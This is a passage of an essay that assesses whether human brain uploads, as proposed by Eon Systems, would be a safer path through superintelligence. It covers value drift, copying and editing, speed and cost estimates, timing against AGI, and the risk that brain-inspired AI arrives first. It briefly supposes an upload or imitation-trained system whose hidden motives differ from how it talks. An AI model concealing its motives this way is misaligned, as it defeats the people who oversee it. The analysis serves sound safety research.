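A working mouse by March 2028 therefore looks very unlikely, unless Eon means something much looser than an emulation. When Eon set that date, no one had mapped even a tenth of a mouse brain at the level of synapses, and mapping is the part of the job that researchers understand best. The human dates are too uncertain to rule much out. Schons cautions that the first human emulation will almost certainly combine data from many people, so it would be a generic human brain and not a copy of any one person's.

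## The claim that uploaded humans would be a safer route through superintelligence

Eon wants to upload people partly because of AI. In the thread that announced the fly, Andregg assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is coming. He wrote that "a few labs build opaque AI systems" and everyone else has to hope those systems are aligned with what people want. He would rather turn people into software. He argued that a good enough upload would feel like the original person, run fast enough to "keep up with AI", and be aligned because it kept that person's values, memories and moral intuitions. Eon goes further in its draft home page, *Upload the Human*, and calls a digital human "aligned by definition".

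For this to work, six things have to be true:

1. Superintelligence is coming, and its makers may fail to align it.
2. An upload with a human's values would be safe.
3. A faithful copy of a brain would keep the person's values.
4. Those values would survive copying, editing and high speed.
5. Uploads would arrive in time to matter.
6. Work on uploads would not produce something more dangerous first.

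Eon and the critics discussed here mostly agree on the first, so the dispute is about the other five.

The idea predates Eon. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation was possible before mid-century if technology kept improving and someone funded the work. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed three reasons why emulations might be safer than other AI. As *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarizes them, people already understand how humans behave, emulations would inherit human values, and the huge scanning effort would give the world time to prepare. Bostrom raised objections to all three.

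Sandberg and Robin Hanson both advise Eon Systems. They don't necessarily endorse the company's argument, and the work of both contains reasons to doubt it.

### Aligned with whom?

A perfect copy of a person would want what that person wants, so "by definition" is right in a narrow sense, but the copy might not be safe for anyone else. In the chapter that *Superintelligence 27* summarizes, Bostrom objects that humans are often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* suspects that at least one person alive would recreate Hell and send others there if they could.

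Supporters of emulation usually answer that society should choose carefully whom to upload. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends uploading people with experience in AI research and no mental disorder, and suggests uploading a whole team of safety researchers at once in case one copy goes wrong. But according to Eon's draft page, the company's first uploads would be terminally ill patients and early adopters. This makes commercial sense because the scan destroys the brain, but it selects people for illness and ability to pay rather than trustworthiness.

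Still, Eon's argument can work even if uploads are flawed. As *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out, they only have to be safer than the alternatives. An upload of an ordinary, decent person might well be safer than an AI whose goals nobody understands, provided the upload really is that person.

### Would a copy keep the person's values?

Bostrom thought that preserving a person's values might require a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker would. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that a cruder technique would come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

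Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more optimistic. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm, and psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people.

A brain probably tolerates some kinds of error better than others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post from April 2026, distinguishes the rules by which neurons respond to input from the rules by which they change over hours and days. The rules for responding seem robust, since people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The rules for change seem delicate, since antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation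 that got the rules for change slightly wrong might therefore be recognizable as the original person but have a different temperament and way of learning.

Researchers would struggle to find the right rules for how synapses change. To see individual synapses throughout a brain, they have to cut it up, so they can't watch the same synapses over time. The scan would also have to capture more than wiring. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion, expects at least dozens of kinds of protein in the cell membrane to matter, each in the right density.

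A developer could prevent the upload's values from drifting by leaving learning out, as the fly model does. Without learning, though, the upload could not form new memories or follow a long line of thought, so it would be little help in managing superintelligence. An upload that can learn would be more useful, but a short test would be weak evidence of its values a year later. Interviewers might confirm that it talks like the original and still miss a slow change in what it cares about.

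### Copying, editing and running faster

Even a perfect upload would have very different surroundings and abilities from the person it came from. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes the objection that these differences might make an emulated brain behave less morally than the original. An upload would also have its own experiences, and a commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expects it to drift away from its original unless someone takes deliberate steps to prevent it.

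Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would copy themselves for work until a copy earned only what it cost to run. The values of the most-copied people could then come to dominate society, even if no individual's values changed. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, which Eth summarizes, employers copy the most profitable workers and favor training and mental "tweaks" that raise profits. Hanson expects these workers to be smarter and more patient than most people today, and perhaps more law-abiding, which could make them careful developers of AI. But their economy would also be more competitive, and Eth worries that rival firms might skimp on safety.

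Andregg counts being "editable" as an advantage of uploads. Eth thinks uploads would avoid edits that might turn them into someone they didn't want to be. That is plausible for the first edit, but a slightly altered mind would have to judge the next one. A series of small edits, each acceptable at the time, could produce someone the original person would have refused to become.

On speed, Andregg notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But each chip would have to simulate millions of neurons. The April 2026 post estimates that one detailed human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. The model would update its neurons every 100 microseconds of simulated time, so at *N* times human speed the chips would have this long for each update:

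100 / N microseconds

With about 20,000 chips, the calculations alone take roughly 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, they have 10 microseconds, which is too little. Hanson's typical upload thinks about 1,000 times faster than a person, which would leave a tenth of a microsecond, less than a message takes to travel between chips and back. Better hardware or simpler models could raise the speed limit, but for now it looks doubtful that uploads could keep up with AI.

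Running one upload would also be expensive, at about $350 million a year by the post's central estimate of $40,000 an hour. Andregg objects to a future in which a few laboratories control the most powerful minds, but at that price very few people could take part in the future he proposes. A developer might cut the cost by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, but the result would be another trained AI, and how closely it would resemble a person over months or years is uncertain.

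### Which comes first?

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites an older forecast by Sandberg, with a median date of 2064 for whole brain emulation. Schons's guess for a human emulation is earlier, in the late 2040s. The April 2026 post, however, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

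AGI could speed up brain emulation, but not without limit. By the post's estimate, if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Researchers would have to grow neurons and measure how they change, scan and test at least one mouse, and then scan a person. Cells take one to three months to mature, however capable the AI is. By the time the first upload was ready, AI would have had another year to improve.

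*A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) argues for emulation as insurance against a stall in AI progress this decade. That was sensible in 2024, but as of December 2026 there is no sign of a stall.

Bostrom pointed out that even if uploads did come first, people or the uploads themselves would probably go on to build more powerful AI, so the world would face two risky transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the second would be safer with uploads in charge, because they could think faster than biological people and help teach an AI human values. This is the best argument for developing uploads first, but it depends on uploads arriving before more powerful AI, which now looks unlikely.

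A global moratorium on advanced AI could restore that order. The April 2026 post treats this as the strongest case for funding emulation and tries to put numbers on it. It guesses that $100 million spent now would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. Suppose that emulation would take 12 months and that a moratorium has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing each month. The chance that the time saved makes the difference is about

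0.3 × h × e^(−12h)

This peaks at only about 0.9%, when *h* is 1/12. The post also gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would allow a moratorium. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 1 in 11,000. If emulations were certain to be useful, the result would be about 1 in 1,100. All the inputs are guesses, but the main problem is clearly that the money buys very little time.

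*NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a workshop that similarly rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

### Brain-like AI that is nobody's copy

A laboratory that learns part of how the brain works might use that knowledge to build a new kind of AI long before it can copy a person. Bostrom called this neuromorphic AI and expected work on emulation to contribute to it. He considered it the most dangerous of the three main routes, because its makers could succeed without understanding what they had built, and it might lack human compassion.

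Eth draws the relationship between AI's similarity to a brain and its safety as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, because it is messier and harder to align. It becomes safer again only when it is very close to a particular human, because the copy then has human values. Eth places a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and a true upload. This is awkward for Eon, since Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people.

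*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, builds on this worry. It argues that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad because AI developers would take the useful parts. Machine learning makes this worse, because researchers who train a network to fill the gaps in a brain model may get a system that works well but isn't much like a person. It might resemble one for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as its inhuman parts learned.

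Andregg says one of his aims is to discover the "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented", which is close to what these critics fear. Eon also claims on its draft page that its AI predicts how neurons fire from anatomy alone with 70% accuracy, but doesn't explain how it measured this. Such a tool would be essential for emulation, and possibly useful to anyone who wanted to use the brain's methods without emulating a person.

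Others are already pursuing those methods directly. Flourish, a startup co-founded by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, has raised $500 million, according to Deutscher (2026) in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. That is about 140 times Eon's only announced round. Flourish plans to study brain tissue with electron microscopes to find ways of building AI that uses less energy. The hope of improving AI by studying brains goes back at least to the early days of the MICrONS mouse project, when Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* (2016) described a race to decipher the brain's algorithms for machine learning.

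It is hard to judge how much Eon adds to this risk. The "net harmful" post concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The April 2026 post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The danger from Eon's present work is therefore probably small, though it would grow if the company got much closer to its goal.

Wiring maps may be among the safer parts of the work. Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping brains could help with AI safety, and a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* explained why. Many small studies already examine how the cortex learns, so a whole-brain map would reveal little new about that learning. Human drives such as compassion seem to depend on a few thousand groups of neurons elsewhere, and biologists carefully describe only about ten of these groups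 a year. A map could show biologists which groups to study first, and their findings might help designers give AI kinder motives. But the same commenter mostly agreed that a project aimed at full human emulation is likely to do harm.

### What the fly adds

Andregg called the fly result great for the feasibility of full emulation. The 2024 feeding experiments modestly support the third premise, since they show that wiring can predict some simple reflexes.

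The fly model provides almost no evidence about character or values. It leaves out learning and neuromodulators, which probably matter a great deal to what a person values, and even a motive as simple as hunger.

The fly also shows the danger of filling gaps with imitation. Eon's draft page describes the fly's behaviors as emerging "from the connectome alone", with no machine learning, but Eon's technical post says the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. This is harmless in a fly's legs. If a trained network replaced missing circuits in a human upload, the upload might speak and joke like the original while some of its motives came from the training, and its friends could not tell by talking to it.

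In a more relevant experiment, researchers could teach a fly to avoid an odor, map her brain, and check whether a simulation built from the map avoided the same odor without further training. Success would show that a scan can preserve something an individual learned, but it would not show that a scan can preserve a person's conscience.
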